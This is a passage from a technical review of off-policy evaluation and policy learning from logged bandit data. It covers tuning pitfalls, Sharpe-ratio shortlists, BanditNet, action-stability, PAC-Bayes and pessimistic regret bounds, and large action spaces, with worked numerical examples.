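| Plain weighting | 54.1 | 51.6 to 56.6 |
| Doubly robust | 57.4 | 43.3 to 71.4 |
| POEM | 58.0 | 54.6 to 61.4 |

The log gives good evidence that POEM, the method with a variance penalty, improved on the existing system and that reward prediction did worse. It does not establish the order of the top three. The doubly robust policy has the second-highest estimate, but its interval includes the estimate for random choice. Paired differences might have separated POEM from plain weighting, but Lefortier and colleagues reported only separate intervals. They also tuned POEM and the doubly robust method very little, so the table compares particular policies more than the methods in general.

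### When tuning makes a policy worse

Most learning methods have hyperparameters, which are settings the analyst must choose, such as the strength of a penalty. Analysts usually learn a policy with each setting on one part of the log, then keep the policy with the highest estimated value on another part. Saito and Nomura showed that the policy chosen this way can perform worse than the organisation's existing one.

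Their simulation had ten actions and rewards of 0 or 1. They used 1,000 records to learn policies and another 1,000 to compare them, and tried 1,000 settings. A common search method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, proposed new settings similar to those that had scored well. The search started from the logging policy, so it could only move to a policy with a higher estimate.

The outcome depended on the quality of the logging policy. When the logging policy chose at random, earning about 67% of the best achievable value, tuning found much better policies. With a moderately good logging policy, the estimates kept rising during the search, but the true value hardly changed. With a logging policy that earned 97% of the best achievable value, the search ended with a substantially worse policy, even though its estimated value was much higher. Doubly robust estimates led to similar results.

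In that last case, picking settings at random gave better policies than the adaptive search, even though the search reached higher estimated values. If a setting scores well by luck, an adaptive search tries more settings like it, and these are likely to share the same errors. Saito and Nomura found that the adaptive search tried more settings with greatly overestimated values.

They proposed two corrections. The first ranks settings by a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate. The second mixes each candidate with the logging policy, and gives the logging policy a larger share if it beats most of the candidates in paired tests. With the near-optimal logging policy, the first correction improved the final value by 1.6% and the second by 23.6%, so most of the protection came from staying close to a policy that already worked. Staying close also slowed the search when the logging policy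 was poor.

The evidence from real data is much weaker. Saito and Nomura used 100,000 records from a fashion retailer with 240 products, and tested the tuned policies on separate records collected while products were recommended at random. With inverse propensity estimates, the corrections raised the click rate from 0.5199% to 0.5214%, averaged over five runs, which is 1.5 more clicks per 100,000 recommendations. Saito and Nomura reported no standard errors for this difference.

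In Saito and Nomura's simulations, 95% lower bounds based on Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities never exceeded the true value, so they were far too cautious. A bound based on the t-distribution was much tighter and exceeded the true value about 5% of the time, as intended. It assumes that the average of the weighted rewards is roughly normal, which may be false in a small log with a few very large weights.

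### Choosing a shortlist for live tests

Many companies use logged data only to shortlist policies, which they then test on real users. Kiyohara and colleagues point out that a bad policy does harm during its test, even if the company never adopts it. In one of their examples, two estimators have the same mean squared error, the same rank correlation and zero regret. One underestimates some good policies, and the other overestimates some bad ones. Only the second ranks bad policies among the top three.

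They therefore propose a measure borrowed from finance, the Sharpe ratio. For a shortlist of k policies, it is the true value of the best one minus the value of the logging policy, divided by the standard deviation of the k true values. If the logging policy's value is 10, a shortlist with values of 14, 13 and 12 has a ratio of 4.9, and one with 14, 8 and 2 has a ratio of 0.8.

The standard deviation is an imperfect measure of risk, because it also rises when a shortlist includes an unusually good policy. Replacing the 14 in the first shortlist with 20 lowers the ratio from 4.9 to 2.8, although every policy is at least as good as before. The ratio also requires the policies' true values, so researchers can use it to compare estimators in simulations, but an organisation cannot calculate it from its log.

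Kiyohara and colleagues compared five estimators on seven simulated control tasks, in which each action also affects later contexts. They ran ten trials per task, each with ten candidate policies and 10,000 logged sequences of decisions. The estimator with the best Sharpe ratio for a shortlist of five differed from the one with the best rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, from the one with the lowest squared error in 42, and from the one with the lowest regret in 59. On one task, the best estimator changed with the length of the shortlist. The choice of measure therefore affects which estimator looks best, but these disagreements are not evidence that the Sharpe ratio is the right measure.

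A benchmark also has to reproduce the way organisations choose between policies using a single log. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies policies that select a fixed number of people for treatment. Its main experiments used a separate log for each candidate policy, based on that policy's own scores, so differences between policies partly reflected differences between their logs. The paper therefore also reports policy selection with a common log.

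The direct method was better than inverse propensity estimation at picking the best candidate in every comparison. With three candidates, its lead was 0.083 with separate logs, 0.105 with a common log that resembled one of the candidates, and 0.056 with a common log unrelated to any of them. With seven candidates, the corresponding leads were 0.044, 0.020 and 0.016. However, the benchmark supports a firm conclusion only for the datasets whose true values are known exactly.

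### The value of improving on a baseline

Before choosing a policy, an organisation may want to know whether any policy in a class is worth adopting. In *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026) estimate the difference in value between the best policy in a class and a baseline, such as treating nobody. If the whole confidence interval for this difference is below the cost of developing a new policy, the project is probably not worthwhile.

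Evaluating a policy on the same records used to learn it overestimates the policy's value. If a single policy is best, this bias becomes negligible as the log grows. But if treatment makes no difference to some group, policies that treat the group can tie for best with policies that do not. The learner then picks whichever policy looks better by chance in the records, and the resulting bias remains comparable to the standard error however long the log is.

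Whitehouse and colleagues avoid this by evaluating each policy only on later records:

1. Learn a policy from the first t − 1 records.
2. Use record t to estimate the policy's advantage over the baseline by inverse propensity weighting.
3. Repeat this for each t and average the results, with less weight on the noisier ones.

A faster version learns a new policy only at intervals that lengthen as the log grows. After an initial period, the method uses every record first to evaluate a policy and then to learn later ones, so it wastes less data than a fixed split. The method also works for adaptive experiments, which gradually assign more people to the actions that seem to work best. The propensities of the other actions may fall towards zero, as long as they fall more slowly than 1/t.

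The learned policies are worse than the best one, which biases the estimate downwards, so the interval is valid only if their regret shrinks faster than the standard error. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that in any one fixed population the regret eventually becomes negligible compared with the standard error, although the theorem gives no sample size at which this happens. Kitagawa and Tetenov's lower bound on regret shrinks at the same 1/√n rate as the standard error when propensities are fixed. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because it uses a different population for each sample size, with effects that become smaller as the log grows.

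In the simulation used to test the method, treatment helped 40% of people, harmed 30% and made no difference to the rest, so many policies tied for best. With 2,000 to 15,000 records, nominal 95% intervals that used the same data for learning and evaluation contained the true value only 51% to 66% of the time. Coverage was close to 95% for both the new method and an even split of the data between learning and evaluation when propensities fell slowly or not at all, and the new method's intervals were narrower. When propensities fell like 1/√t, the new method's coverage dropped to about 80%.

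A second test used 14,116 people's ratings of jokes, and one of its six actions was an exact copy of another. Using the same data twice gave average estimates between 2.46 and 3.73, when the true value was about 2.20, and the intervals contained the true value at most 10% of the time.

Whitehouse and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Stefano Caria and colleagues with Syrian refugees and Jordanian citizens looking for work in Jordan. Participants were assigned to receive cash, help preparing for interviews, or a nudge to plan their job search, or to a control condition with only a very small payment and a leaflet. The table shows how much the best policy would raise employment, in percentage points, compared with assigning everyone to the control condition. The Bayesian estimates use Caria and colleagues' method, which assumes the best policy is unique.

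| | Six weeks | Two months | Four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, new method | 0.3 (−2.0 to 2.5) | 2.1 (−1.5 to 5.7) | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.5) |
| Everyone, Bayesian | 1.7 (0.1 to 3.3) | 4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 2.7 (0.6 to 4.9) |
| Syrians, new method | 0.3 (−2.7 to 3.3) | 7.1 (1.3 to 13.0) | 3.4 (−0.7 to 7.5) |
| Syrians, Bayesian | 1.5 (−0.7 to 3.9) | 8.3 (4.1 to 12.6) | 5.0 (1.5 to 8.7) |

All three Bayesian intervals for the whole sample exclude zero, but none of the new method's intervals do. Whitehouse and colleagues emphasise the result for Syrians after two months, which they describe as a benefit of targeting. The interval for that result is one of nine they report, including three for Jordanians, and it would include zero after a standard correction for nine comparisons.

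The baseline matters here too. The learned policies gave cash to many of the groups, so giving cash to everyone might achieve the same gain over the control condition. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a related problem. If the data are too noisy to identify the best single action, an organisation may pick a poor one as its baseline. Part of a contextual policy's measured advantage then comes from avoiding that mistake, and does not show that different people need different actions.

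### When a live trial is needed

An analyst can use a log to establish that one policy is better than another if four conditions hold. The log must contain enough of the actions on which the policies disagree, and the logged actions must be independent of the potential outcomes given the context. The analyst must have fixed both policies without using the evaluation records. Finally, the paired confidence interval for the difference between the policies must exclude zero after a correction for the number of comparisons.

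Ranking all the candidates requires more evidence than comparing each one with the existing policy. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and the standard correction for multiple comparisons raises the required difference from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.3. Comparing the ten only with the existing policy requires 2.8. In practice, a log often contains enough data to reject the worst candidates but not to rank the best.

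The number of records required depends mainly on how well the log covers the cases where the policies disagree. In the coin-toss example, the expected difference reached 1.96 standard errors at about 1,900 records. If the logging policy had taken π's action only 5% of the time for the people on whom the policies disagree, about 12,000 records would have been needed. If it had never taken that action for them, ranking the policies would have required a trial or an assumption about the missing rewards. A trial is also safer if staff used information that isn't in the log, or if the population has changed.

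An organisation that expects to compare policies later can plan its logging accordingly. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas and Persson (2026) explain that taking high-reward actions more often reduces the variance of later estimates, but may leave the log with too little evidence about other actions that a future candidate policy would take.

When a trial is necessary, it can be smaller than the usual A/B test, which assigns each person to one of two policies and compares the average rewards. In the coin-toss example, it would take about 9,600 people in an A/B test for the expected difference to reach 1.96 standard errors, because most of the noise comes from people whom both policies treat alike. If the organisation instead randomised only the people on whom the policies disagree, and compared the average rewards within that group, it would need about 920 applicants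 and would randomise only 92 of them. With that many applicants, the chance of a significant result would be only about one half, and raising it to 80% would take twice as many.

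## Neural networks and other very large classes (2018 to 2026)

The guarantees so far require a small class of policies, as measured by the number of policies, the VC dimension or the covering number. Classes of modern neural networks are too large for these guarantees to be useful. Brandfonbrener and colleagues start from a 2016 finding that image-recognition networks can fit a training set perfectly even when its labels are random. The supervised bounds are useless for networks that can fit any labelling, yet networks of this size classify new images very well after training on correct labels. If policies behaved the same way, an organisation could stop restricting its class of policies and avoid most of the approximation error.

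### BanditNet

In 2018, Joachims and colleagues trained a large network on logged data with a method called BanditNet. The network gives a probability for each action, so it is already a randomised policy. They used losses, so lower is better, and looked for the policy with the lowest self-normalised estimate, R̂/Ŝ, where R̂ is the plain weighted estimate and Ŝ the average weight. Because this ratio does not suit training on small batches of records, BanditNet subtracts a constant from every loss instead. Three steps show why this works:

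1. Let S be the average weight of the policy with the lowest ratio. Among all policies with that average weight, it also has the lowest R̂, because they share a denominator.
2. Instead of enforcing that average weight, charge a price λ for it and minimise R̂ − λŜ.
3. This equals (1/n) · Σ (ℓᵢ − λ) · wᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss of record i and wᵢ its weight. It is the plain estimate with every loss reduced by λ, and it is a sum over records.

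S is unknown in advance, so BanditNet trains a network for each of several constants and keeps the network with the lowest self-normalised estimate. Larger constants lead to larger average weights, so the trained policies range from ones that avoid the logged actions to ones that copy them.

The test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. The logging policy picked a label for each image and was wrong 49% of the time. The loss was 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. As the log grew, BanditNet's error on new images fell from 13% to 8.2%, and with the longest logs it matched the same network trained on all the correct labels. Constants between 0.8 and 1.0 worked well, but with a constant of zero the network did worse than the logging policy.

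This result was encouraging for unrestricted classes, but the log was unusually informative because about half of its records showed the correct label. The 0-or-1 losses also made the problem easier, for a reason Brandfonbrener and colleagues explained three years later.

### Bandit error

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare two policies learned from the same class and the same people. One comes from full feedback, where each record shows the reward of every action, and the other comes from the log. This splits the usual estimation error in two:

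V(best in class) − V(learned) = [V(best in class) − V(full feedback)] + [V(full feedback) − V(learned)].

The first bracket is the loss from a finite sample with noisy rewards, which also occurs in supervised learning. The second is the bandit error, the further loss from seeing only one outcome per person. Adding the approximation error gives the regret against the first-best policy.

Bandit error can be negative. If the logging policy was nearly optimal and the rewards were very noisy, the logged actions may be a better guide than the rewards, and a learner that copies them can do better than one with full feedback.

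### Why a flexible policy copies the log

Suppose an applicant would earn $20,000 with training and $15,000 without it, and a coin toss decides whether she gets it. The policy class is flexible enough to treat her differently from everyone else. Her term in the inverse propensity estimate is $40,000 times the policy's probability of training her if she was trained, and $30,000 times its probability of not training her if she was not. The learned policy maximises this estimate, so it repeats the result of the coin toss, even though she would earn more with training.

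| Objective | Best output if the log shows training | Best output if the log shows no training | Can one output be best in both cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward | Train | Don't train | No |
| Squared prediction error | Predict $20,000 with training | Predict $15,000 without it | Yes, by making both predictions |
| Weighted reward after subtracting $17,500 | Train | Train | Yes |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective action-stable at a data point if a single output is optimal whichever action the log contains. Squared error always has this property, because predicting the true reward of every action is always optimal. A weighted policy objective has it only if exactly one action has a positive reward after the offset, if there is one, is applied.

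The offset of $17,500 works for this applicant because it lies between her two potential earnings. For someone who would earn $30,000 with training and $25,000 without it, both rewards would still be positive after subtracting the offset, and the policy would again copy the log. In every context, a suitable offset has to lie below the reward of the best action and above the rewards of all the others. Finding such offsets is about as hard as learning the rewards themselves.

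This is the same kind of failure as propensity overfitting, but the definition specifies exactly when it occurs and separates it from the variance of the weights. When a class can optimise every record separately, only the sign of each weighted reward matters, so the failure occurs even if the log was randomised with known, equal probabilities. A small class avoids this because its rules must treat many people alike. A schooling threshold cannot match the random assignments of thousands of individuals, so the records of similar people are averaged, and the higher earnings of those who were trained count in favour of training.

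Doubly robust scores do not always avoid the problem, even with cross-fitting and an exactly correct reward model. Suppose a coin toss picks between two actions. The first always earns 0, and the second earns 1 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of −0.5. When the second action is picked and earns 1, its score is −0.5 + 1.5 × 2 = 2.5, while the first action's score is 0. A policy that can fit each record separately will choose the second action for that record, although it is worse on average.

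### What the theorems guarantee

For reward prediction, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret against the first-best policy:

regret ≤ (2/√τ) · √e,

where τ is the floor on the propensities and e is the mean squared error of the predicted expected rewards, averaged over the contexts and actions in the log. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy picks the action with the highest prediction, so its regret is at most the prediction error for its own action plus that for the best action.
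2. Each average error is at most the square root of the corresponding average squared error.
3. The log contains every action with probability at least τ, so the squared error on any policy's actions is at most 1/τ times the squared error on the logged ones.

The size of the class does not appear in the bound, so any result showing that a huge model predicts well also gives a guarantee for its policy. For uniformly random logs, the bound is √2 times Beygelzimer and Langford's, but it also covers non-uniform logs.

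However, the results that bound e assume that the true reward function is, for example, smooth or linear. Dropping the restriction on the class therefore brings back an assumption about how rewards vary with the context, which welfare maximisation over a restricted class did not need.

For weighted policy optimisation, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret. With two actions and a class that can fit every record, the average regret on the contexts in the log is at least

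τ · E[u(x) · Δ(x)],

where u(x) is the probability that the objective is unstable in context x, and Δ(x) is the difference between the two actions' expected rewards. If all rewards are positive, u(x) is 1. With a coin toss and a difference of $5,000 for everyone, the bound is $2,500, so the learned policy does no better on these people than the coin toss did. The bound rises with τ, although more randomisation normally makes a log more useful.

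This result covers only the contexts in the log, and a policy might still do well on new ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that one simple method, which treats each new person according to the single most similar record, does not. In their example, one action always earns 1, the other always earns 1 + Δ, and the logged actions were chosen by coin toss. With weighted optimisation, the method repeats the nearest person's logged action, which is the worse one half the time. Its regret stays at Δ/2 however long the log is, while the same method with full feedback has zero regret in the limit. Predicting rewards from the nearest record also finds the best policy.

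Using many neighbours instead of one would solve this example, because the records of the better action have more total weight. But such a policy could no longer fit every record separately, so this solution again restricts the class of policies.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues conjectured a similar lower bound for neural networks but could not prove it. A network might smooth out the coin tosses as it generalises, so the evidence for networks comes from experiments.

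### The experiments

Their artificial problem had two actions, ten context variables and 100 records, and the logging policy chose each action with equal probability. The expected rewards were linear in the context, and the observed rewards had little noise. The network had one hidden layer of 512 units, so it could easily fit all 100 records.

One test kept the contexts and rewards fixed and redrew the logged actions 20 times. Policies learned by weighting differed greatly from one redraw to the next, while those based on reward prediction hardly changed. In a second test, on 50 new datasets, bandit error was essentially zero for reward prediction and much larger for weighting. The design favours reward prediction because the reward function is smooth and almost noiseless, which makes it easy to learn. It also puts weighting at a disadvantage because the rewards are often both positive or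 both negative, in about three quarters of contexts by a rough calculation.

They then returned to CIFAR-10, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one, and compared two versions of weighted optimisation. One added 0.1 to every reward, giving 1.1 and 0.1. The other subtracted 0.1, giving 0.9 and −0.1, which is equivalent to a BanditNet constant of 0.9. The ranking of policies by true value is the same under both versions, but only the second is action-stable, because it gives a positive reward only to the right label.

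The unstable version of weighting had by far the largest bandit error. Reward prediction had the smallest on both the uniformly random log and the log design from the BanditNet study, although the stable version of weighting did about as well on the BanditNet design. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained each method only once per log, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two versions of weighting was large. Stopping training early might have helped the unstable version, since its performance on new images peaked and then fell.

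These results explain why earlier tests had missed the problem. Researchers usually made their logs from classification data, where the correct label has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Any offset between 0 and 1 separates the best action from the others in every context. Outcomes such as earnings, health and time spent on a website rarely have this form, so success on converted classification data is weak evidence that a large network trained by weighting will learn a good policy from them.

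Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that weighted optimisation may have lower regret than reward prediction if the models are small and misspecified, some actions are very rare, there is hidden confounding, or actions are continuous. Their bounds for finite classes show part of the trade-off. The bound for weighting grows like 1/τ. The bound for reward prediction grows only like 1/√τ, but it includes an extra term for the error of the best model in the class, which more data does not remove.

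### Charging for distance from a reference policy

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds allow a very large class but penalise each policy for its distance from a reference policy. In these bounds, a randomised policy is a probability distribution Q over fixed rules, and it draws a rule from Q for each person. The analyst chooses a reference distribution P before seeing the log. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is zero if Q and P are equal and grows as Q puts more probability on rules that are unlikely under P.

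If P spreads its probability evenly over m rules and Q always picks the same one, the divergence is ln m, the same logarithm as in the finite-class bound. If P instead gives that rule a probability of one in ten, the divergence is about 2.3, even if there are infinitely many other rules. A good initial guess can therefore keep the divergence as small as restricting the class would.

London and Sandler proved a PAC-Bayes bound for clipped inverse propensity estimates and based P on the logging policy, which is allowed because that policy existed before the log. The penalty that did so well on CIFAR-100, which grows with distance from the logging policy, comes from their theorem. An organisation that does not know its logging policy can estimate it from the logged actions. Doing so lowered the average reward by only 0.01 on CIFAR-100 and by less than 0.001 on Fashion-MNIST.

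The bound was too weak to certify an improvement over the logging policy. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, computed it for logs made from four classification datasets, with logging policies that ranged from nearly random to nearly deterministic. In every case, the learned policy's guaranteed performance was worse than the logging policy's actual performance.

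They derived tighter bounds and proposed a simple decision procedure. The organisation learns the policy with the best guarantee, adopts it if its guaranteed performance exceeds that of the existing policy, and otherwise keeps collecting data. The whole log can be used for learning because no records need to be held out for tuning. The new bounds guaranteed an improvement in most cases, and one of them, which subtracts one half from each reward as the offset tree does, did so in every case.

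### One bound, term by term

A later bound has a simpler form. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, use losses between −1 and 0. In a slightly weakened version, their result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

R(π_Q) ≤ −(1/n) · Σ π_Q(aᵢ|xᵢ) · ln(1 − λℓᵢ/pᵢ)/λ + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/(λn).

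- R(π_Q) is the true risk of the randomised policy.
- The sum is an estimate of risk in which a logarithm shrinks the large weighted losses. With λ at 0.01, a loss of −1 with a propensity of 0.5 counts as −1.98 instead of −2, while one with a propensity of 0.001 counts as −240 instead of −1,000. The shrinkage never makes a policy look better than the plain estimate would.
- KL(Q‖P) is the charge for moving away from the reference.
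- ln(1/δ) is the price of confidence, about 3 for 95 per cent.
- λ is a positive constant fixed in advance. A larger λ reduces the last term but shrinks the estimate more.

With 10,000 records and λ at 0.01, λn is 100. The penalty for a policy with a divergence of 10 from the reference is then (10 + 3)/100 = 0.13, where the best and worst possible risks differ by 1. For a divergence of 100 the penalty is 1.03, which exceeds that whole range, so the bound is uninformative however good the policy is. If λ falls like 1/√n, the penalty for a given divergence falls at the same rate, and a million records would reduce 1.03 to about 0.10. The penalty delays the choice of a policy far from the reference but, unlike approximation error, shrinks to zero as the log grows.

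In 200 tests on logs made from classification data, policies learned by minimising this bound were guaranteed to close an average of 26% of the gap between the logging policy's score and a perfect score. They actually closed an average of 37%. A follow-up paper, *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025), points out that the theory still includes a variance-like term that does not vanish even if the logging policy is already the best one. It also modifies the method for data that arrive in successive batches.

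These tests used linear policies. For a network, Q usually adds random noise to each parameter. If P and Q add normal noise with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their central parameters divided by 2σ². Suppose learning moves each of a million parameters by 0.01. If σ is 1, the divergence is 50, but noise that large would make most networks perform badly. If σ is 0.1, the divergence is 5,000, which makes the bound useless for a log of 10,000 records. The number of parameters therefore still matters indirectly. Even so, *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) reports randomised neural network policies with competitive rewards and non-vacuous guarantees. This does not refute the conjecture about networks, because a policy that has to stay near a reference is not free to fit every record.

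### When there are a million actions

A class can also be very large because there are many actions, as when a shop recommends one product from a large catalogue. Aouali and Sakhi attribute the weak results of weighting in such problems to the difficulty of searching the class. They adapted earlier proofs to show that, in some problems with k actions, gradient ascent on a weighted estimate can be stuck for a number of steps proportional to k, and that the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with k.

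The usual policy gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If an action's probability is one in a million, a small increase in its score raises that probability by only about a millionth as much, so the learner gets very little signal. The logarithm of the probability rises by nearly as much as the score. Aouali and Sakhi therefore recommend maximising a weighted sum of log-probabilities, which has no poor local maxima if the scores are linear in the parameters.

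This objective does not estimate a policy's value, and the policy that optimises it can differ from the best policy. With inverse propensity weights, unlimited data and no restriction on the class, the optimal policy under this objective chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their expected rewards. If two actions earn 0.6 and 0.4, it picks the better one only 60% of the time, for a value of 0.52 instead of 0.6. An organisation can avoid this loss by always taking the most probable action. London and Sandler's version of the objective raised the average reward on CIFAR-100 from 0.555 to 0.614, but that test could not reveal the weakness because CIFAR-100 is a classification dataset, where wrong labels earn nothing and the loss does not arise.

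Aouali and Sakhi also make the search easier by restricting the policy. They can allow only actions that appear in the log, which loses nothing under plain weighting because the other actions add nothing to the estimate. They can also group similar actions, let a reward model pick the best action in each group, and learn only which group to choose. Either restriction may exclude the best action, but the learner can still find a better policy because it can search the smaller class properly. This benefit is separate from the reduction in estimation error and does not appear in any bound that assumes a perfect search.

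Reward models can also use records of one action to predict the rewards of another. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, does this by assuming that the parameters describing different actions depend on a common hidden structure. The average regret then shrinks like 1/√n, even if the log does not contain every action. In experiments, the advantage over using a separate reward model for each action grew with the number of actions. The guarantee is an average over problems drawn from the assumed model, so it does not cover cases where an action missing from the log does not fit the pattern of the others.

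## Guarantees when the log covers few actions, and faster rates (2022 to 2026)

A regret bound for plain maximisation depends on the smallest propensity among the actions that policies in the class might choose. A large class nearly always contains a policy that chooses an action rarely seen in the log, so the bound can be useless even when the log covers the good policies well. This problem is especially common in logs from adaptive experiments. Since 2022, several groups have proved guarantees that depend mainly on how well the log covers one good policy. Separate work shows that regret can shrink faster than 1/√n if few people are borderline cases.

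### Why one well-covered policy is enough

Suppose an analyst can compute an error bound B(π) for each policy π, and with high probability every estimate V̂(π) is within B(π) of the true value V(π). Pessimism picks the policy with the highest lower bound, V̂(π) − B(π). Call this policy π̂, and let π* be any other policy in the class, such as the best one. The argument behind the 2015 variance penalty then takes this general form:

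V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − B(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − B(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2B(π*).

The first step holds because the lower bound is valid, the second because π̂ has the highest lower bound, and the third because the estimate for π* is at most B(π*) too low.

The regret against π* is therefore at most 2B(π*), however large the learned policy's own error bound is. For plain maximisation, the same steps bound the regret by B(π*) + B(π̂), where π̂, the policy with the highest estimate, often has a large error. If B is 0.03 for the best policy and 0.50 for the worst-covered one, the guaranteed bound on regret is 0.06 with pessimism and 0.53 with plain maximisation.

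*Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, 2023) points out that the lower bound must be valid for every policy but needs to be close to the true value for only one good policy.

### What the guarantees assume about the log

The 2015 method capped the weights, which biased its estimates. In *Policy learning "without" overlap*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) removed the cap by proving a version of Bernstein's inequality that allows weights of any size. They penalise a doubly robust estimate by a multiple of its estimated standard error. The multiple depends on the Natarajan dimension of the class, which extends the VC dimension to more than two actions. This dimension is the largest number of people for whom the class contains a rule for every way of assigning each person one of two given actions.

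Let d be this dimension and τ* the lowest propensity of any action that the best policy in the class takes. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret against that policy shrinks like √(d/(τ*·n)), and a matching lower bound shows that no method has a better worst-case rate under the same condition. The propensities of all other actions can be arbitrarily small. In an adaptive experiment, they can even fall towards zero arbitrarily fast, as long as the propensities of the best policy's actions stay above a fixed positive level.

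As with POEM, the standard error in the penalty makes the search difficult, and Jin and colleagues use an approximate algorithm. Wang and colleagues designed a penalty that avoids this problem. In terms of value, they subtract a constant β times the average over the log of

Σₐ π(a|x)/p(a|x).

This is equivalent to giving every action a penalty of β/p(a|x), which is larger for rare actions. The best policy can then be found with one run of software for cost-sensitive classification, in which each example has a separate cost for every label. The resulting bound is weaker than the one for the variance penalty, because the new penalty is an upper limit on the variance. In tests on logs made from classification data, the method still did better than plain weighting in a wide range of settings.

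The expected value of that sum is the coverage ratio, as Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, call it. For a policy that picks one action per context, it is the average of 1/p for the chosen actions. A policy whose action always has a propensity of 0.5 has a ratio of 2, and one whose action always has a propensity of 0.05 has a ratio of 20. (Gabbianelli and colleagues describe the ratio as lowest when a policy equals the logging policy. In fact it is lowest for the policy that always takes the most commonly logged action.)

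The main term of Wang and colleagues' bound depends on the comparison policy's coverage ratio. But they also require every action to have a positive propensity in every context, and a second term depends on the smallest propensity. That term shrinks like 1/n, so it matters less in a long log. But with 1,000 policies, 10,000 records and a smallest propensity of 0.001, it is still about 1 before its constant factor, when rewards range only from 0 to 1.

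### Adding a constant to every propensity

Gabbianelli and colleagues removed that condition with a small change to the inverse propensity estimate. They add a constant γ to each propensity:

Ṽ(π) = (1/n) · Σ π(aᵢ|xᵢ)·rᵢ/(p(aᵢ|xᵢ) + γ).

This "implicit exploration" estimate comes from research on algorithms that learn while making decisions. It has this name because the constant works as if the logging policy had explored a little more than it did. The learner picks the policy with the highest Ṽ, which again takes one run of classification software.

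The estimate needs no separate penalty because it is already too low on average. If a policy's action has propensity p and average reward r, the policy matches a share p of the records, each with weight 1/(p + γ). The average estimate is therefore r·p/(p + γ), which is r·γ/(p + γ) below r. With γ at 0.033, the estimate averages 94% of the true value for an action with propensity 0.5, 61% at 0.05, and 3% at 0.001. Policies that rely on rare actions therefore score poorly unless the log becomes long enough to justify a smaller γ.

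The proof exploits an asymmetry in the errors of weighted estimates. Rewards are never negative, so neither is the estimate, and it can never be too low by more than the policy's true value. But a single record with a propensity of 0.001 has an ordinary weight of 1,000 and can push the estimate far too high. Earlier proofs used the same margin of error in both directions, which made them needlessly cautious about underestimates. Gabbianelli and colleagues bound the two errors separately. With m policies, each of these statements holds for the whole class with probability at least 1 − δ:

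- No estimate is too high by more than ln(m/δ)/(2γn).
- No estimate is too low by more than ln(m/δ)/(2γn) + 2γ·C(π).

C(π) is a smoothed coverage ratio. For a policy that picks one action per context, it is the average of r/(p + γ) for the chosen actions. The limit on overestimates contains no propensities. The guarantee for a pessimistic learner requires that limit to hold for every policy, because any policy might be chosen after a chance overestimate, but it requires the limit on underestimates only for the comparison policy.

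The limit on overestimates takes four steps:

1. Let z be a record's ordinary weighted reward, which has an expected value of V(π). Adding γ to the propensity reduces it to some smaller number u, and a little algebra shows that u is at most ln(1 + 2γz)/(2γ).
2. So exp(2γu) is at most 1 + 2γz. The expected value of the latter expression is 1 + 2γV(π), which is at most exp(2γV(π)).
3. Multiplying over n independent records shows that exp(2γn·(Ṽ(π) − V(π))) has an expected value of at most 1.
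4. A non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 has at most a 1/c chance of reaching c. The chance that Ṽ(π) is too high by ε or more is therefore at most exp(−2γnε), and adding up these chances for all m policies gives the limit.

The variance of the weights never enters, so it does not matter if that variance is enormous. Combining the two limits gives the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret against any policy π* in the class is at most

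ln(2m/δ)/(γn) + 2γ·C(π*).

If γ is √(ln(2m/δ)/n), this becomes (2C(π*) + 1) · √(ln(2m/δ)/n).

For 1,000 policies, 10,000 records and 95 per cent confidence, that choice of γ is 0.033. The table shows the resulting limits on regret if the comparison policy's average reward is 1, the least favourable case.

| Propensity of the comparison policy's action | γ = 0.033 | γ tuned to the coverage |
|---|---|---|
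| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Bernstein's inequality gave a bound of 0.43 for plain maximisation with the same number of policies and records, when every policy's actions had a propensity of at least 0.05. The new guarantee is therefore little better if the comparison policy has poor coverage, and without tuning it is worse. It improves on the Bernstein bound when the comparison policy has good coverage and others do not. If a few policies in the class relied on actions with a propensity of 0.001, the Bernstein bound would rise above 1 and guarantee nothing, while the new one would stay at 0.15.

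Tuning γ in this way requires knowing the best policy's coverage before finding that policy. Gabbianelli and colleagues also describe a version that uses a different constant for each policy and achieves the tuned bound without knowing which policy is best. But this version can no longer select a policy with a single run of classification software, and they leave open whether any method can have both advantages.

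The guarantee also holds when the log has gaps. Suppose the comparison policy's action has a propensity of 0.5 for 98% of people, but the logging policy never took it for the other 2%. The limit on regret then rises from 0.15 to 0.19. The extra 0.04 is twice the share of people without coverage, and a longer log does not remove it.

| Method | Coverage needed for the comparison policy | Coverage needed for other policies |
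|---|---|---|
| Standard-error penalty (2022) | Propensities above a floor in every context | None |
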